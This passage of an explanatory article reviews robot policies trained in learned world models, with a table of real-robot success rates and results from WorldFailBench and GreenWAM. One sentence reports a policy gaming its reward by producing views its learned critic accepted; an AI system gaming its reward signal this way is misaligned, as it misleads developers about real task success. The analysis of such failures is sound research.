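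The benefit of imagination itself is less certain. Training without it barely helped in the WoVR experiments but nearly matched MERL in the other paper. The two papers used different tasks and training setups, and a weak baseline can make imagination look more useful than it is.

### Success on physical robots

A robot's success in the real world is stronger evidence than a video score because errors in the learned reward or the world model can't inflate it. Whether the lid is on the pot doesn't depend on how the critic scored similar attempts during training or how the world model predicted they would go. Several policies trained in generated worlds have succeeded on real robots, and the table shows their success rates in percent.

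| Method and robot | Trials per policy | Before | Comparison | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, Franka arm | 90 | 51.1 | 64.5 (WMPO) | 80.0 |
| WoVR, Piper arm | 90 | 15.5 | 18.9 (WMPO) | 28.9 |
| HaWMPO, G1 humanoid | 40 | 67.5 | 72.5 (WoVR) | 80.0 |
| MERL, PiPER X arm | 40 | 35.0 | 55.0 (no imagination) | 80.0 |

WoVR's gain on the Franka arm is far too large to be chance. HaWMPO's lead over WoVR is only three successes in 40 trials, which could easily be chance. MERL gives the best evidence that imagination itself helped, because the policy trained without it used the same demonstrations and the same number of updates. Updating the world model without trust estimates reached 60.0%, but the uncertainty range for that result overlaps with MERL's. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to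 75.1%.

### What the policies learned

The Assemble-Nut policy learned to produce views that its critic accepted. The WoVR policies learned more than that, since their improvements carried over to real objects. Before training in imagination, the Franka arm often dropped a piece of bread too early or failed to release it over the toaster. Both mistakes were much rarer afterwards. The arm also reached a drawer's handle and pulled the drawer open more often. These tasks depend on contact, so the policy must have become better at controlling when and where the arm touches things.

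A policy can succeed without a general understanding of contact or cause. It can learn the right moment to open the gripper above one toaster and still learn nothing that would help with a heavier loaf or a slippery handle. MERL's trials went a little further by using new positions and colours, but colour doesn't affect how a lid has to be held. Changing an object's weight or friction would be a better test, because the policy would have to change its grip to succeed.

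A robot policy can also correctly predict that its actions will fail and still take them. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot model that predicts video as well as choosing actions. In 19 of 20 failures examined in familiar scenes, the model had predicted the outcome correctly. For instance, it predicted that a block would never leave the gripper and still chose the movements that led to this. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene, such as when the model grasped the wrong object, as it had predicted it would. A policy's success rate, high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether it has physical knowledge.

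For now, tests under changed conditions have to take place outside the learned world. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, looked for small changes to a simulated scene, such as moving or turning an object, that sharply reduced a policy's success. They then ran the same policies in seven world models. In 95.2% of the comparisons on one set of tasks for two-armed robots, the world model understated the change in success. A developer who relied on one of these models could conclude that a policy still works when a basket has been moved, when the real robot would usually fail.
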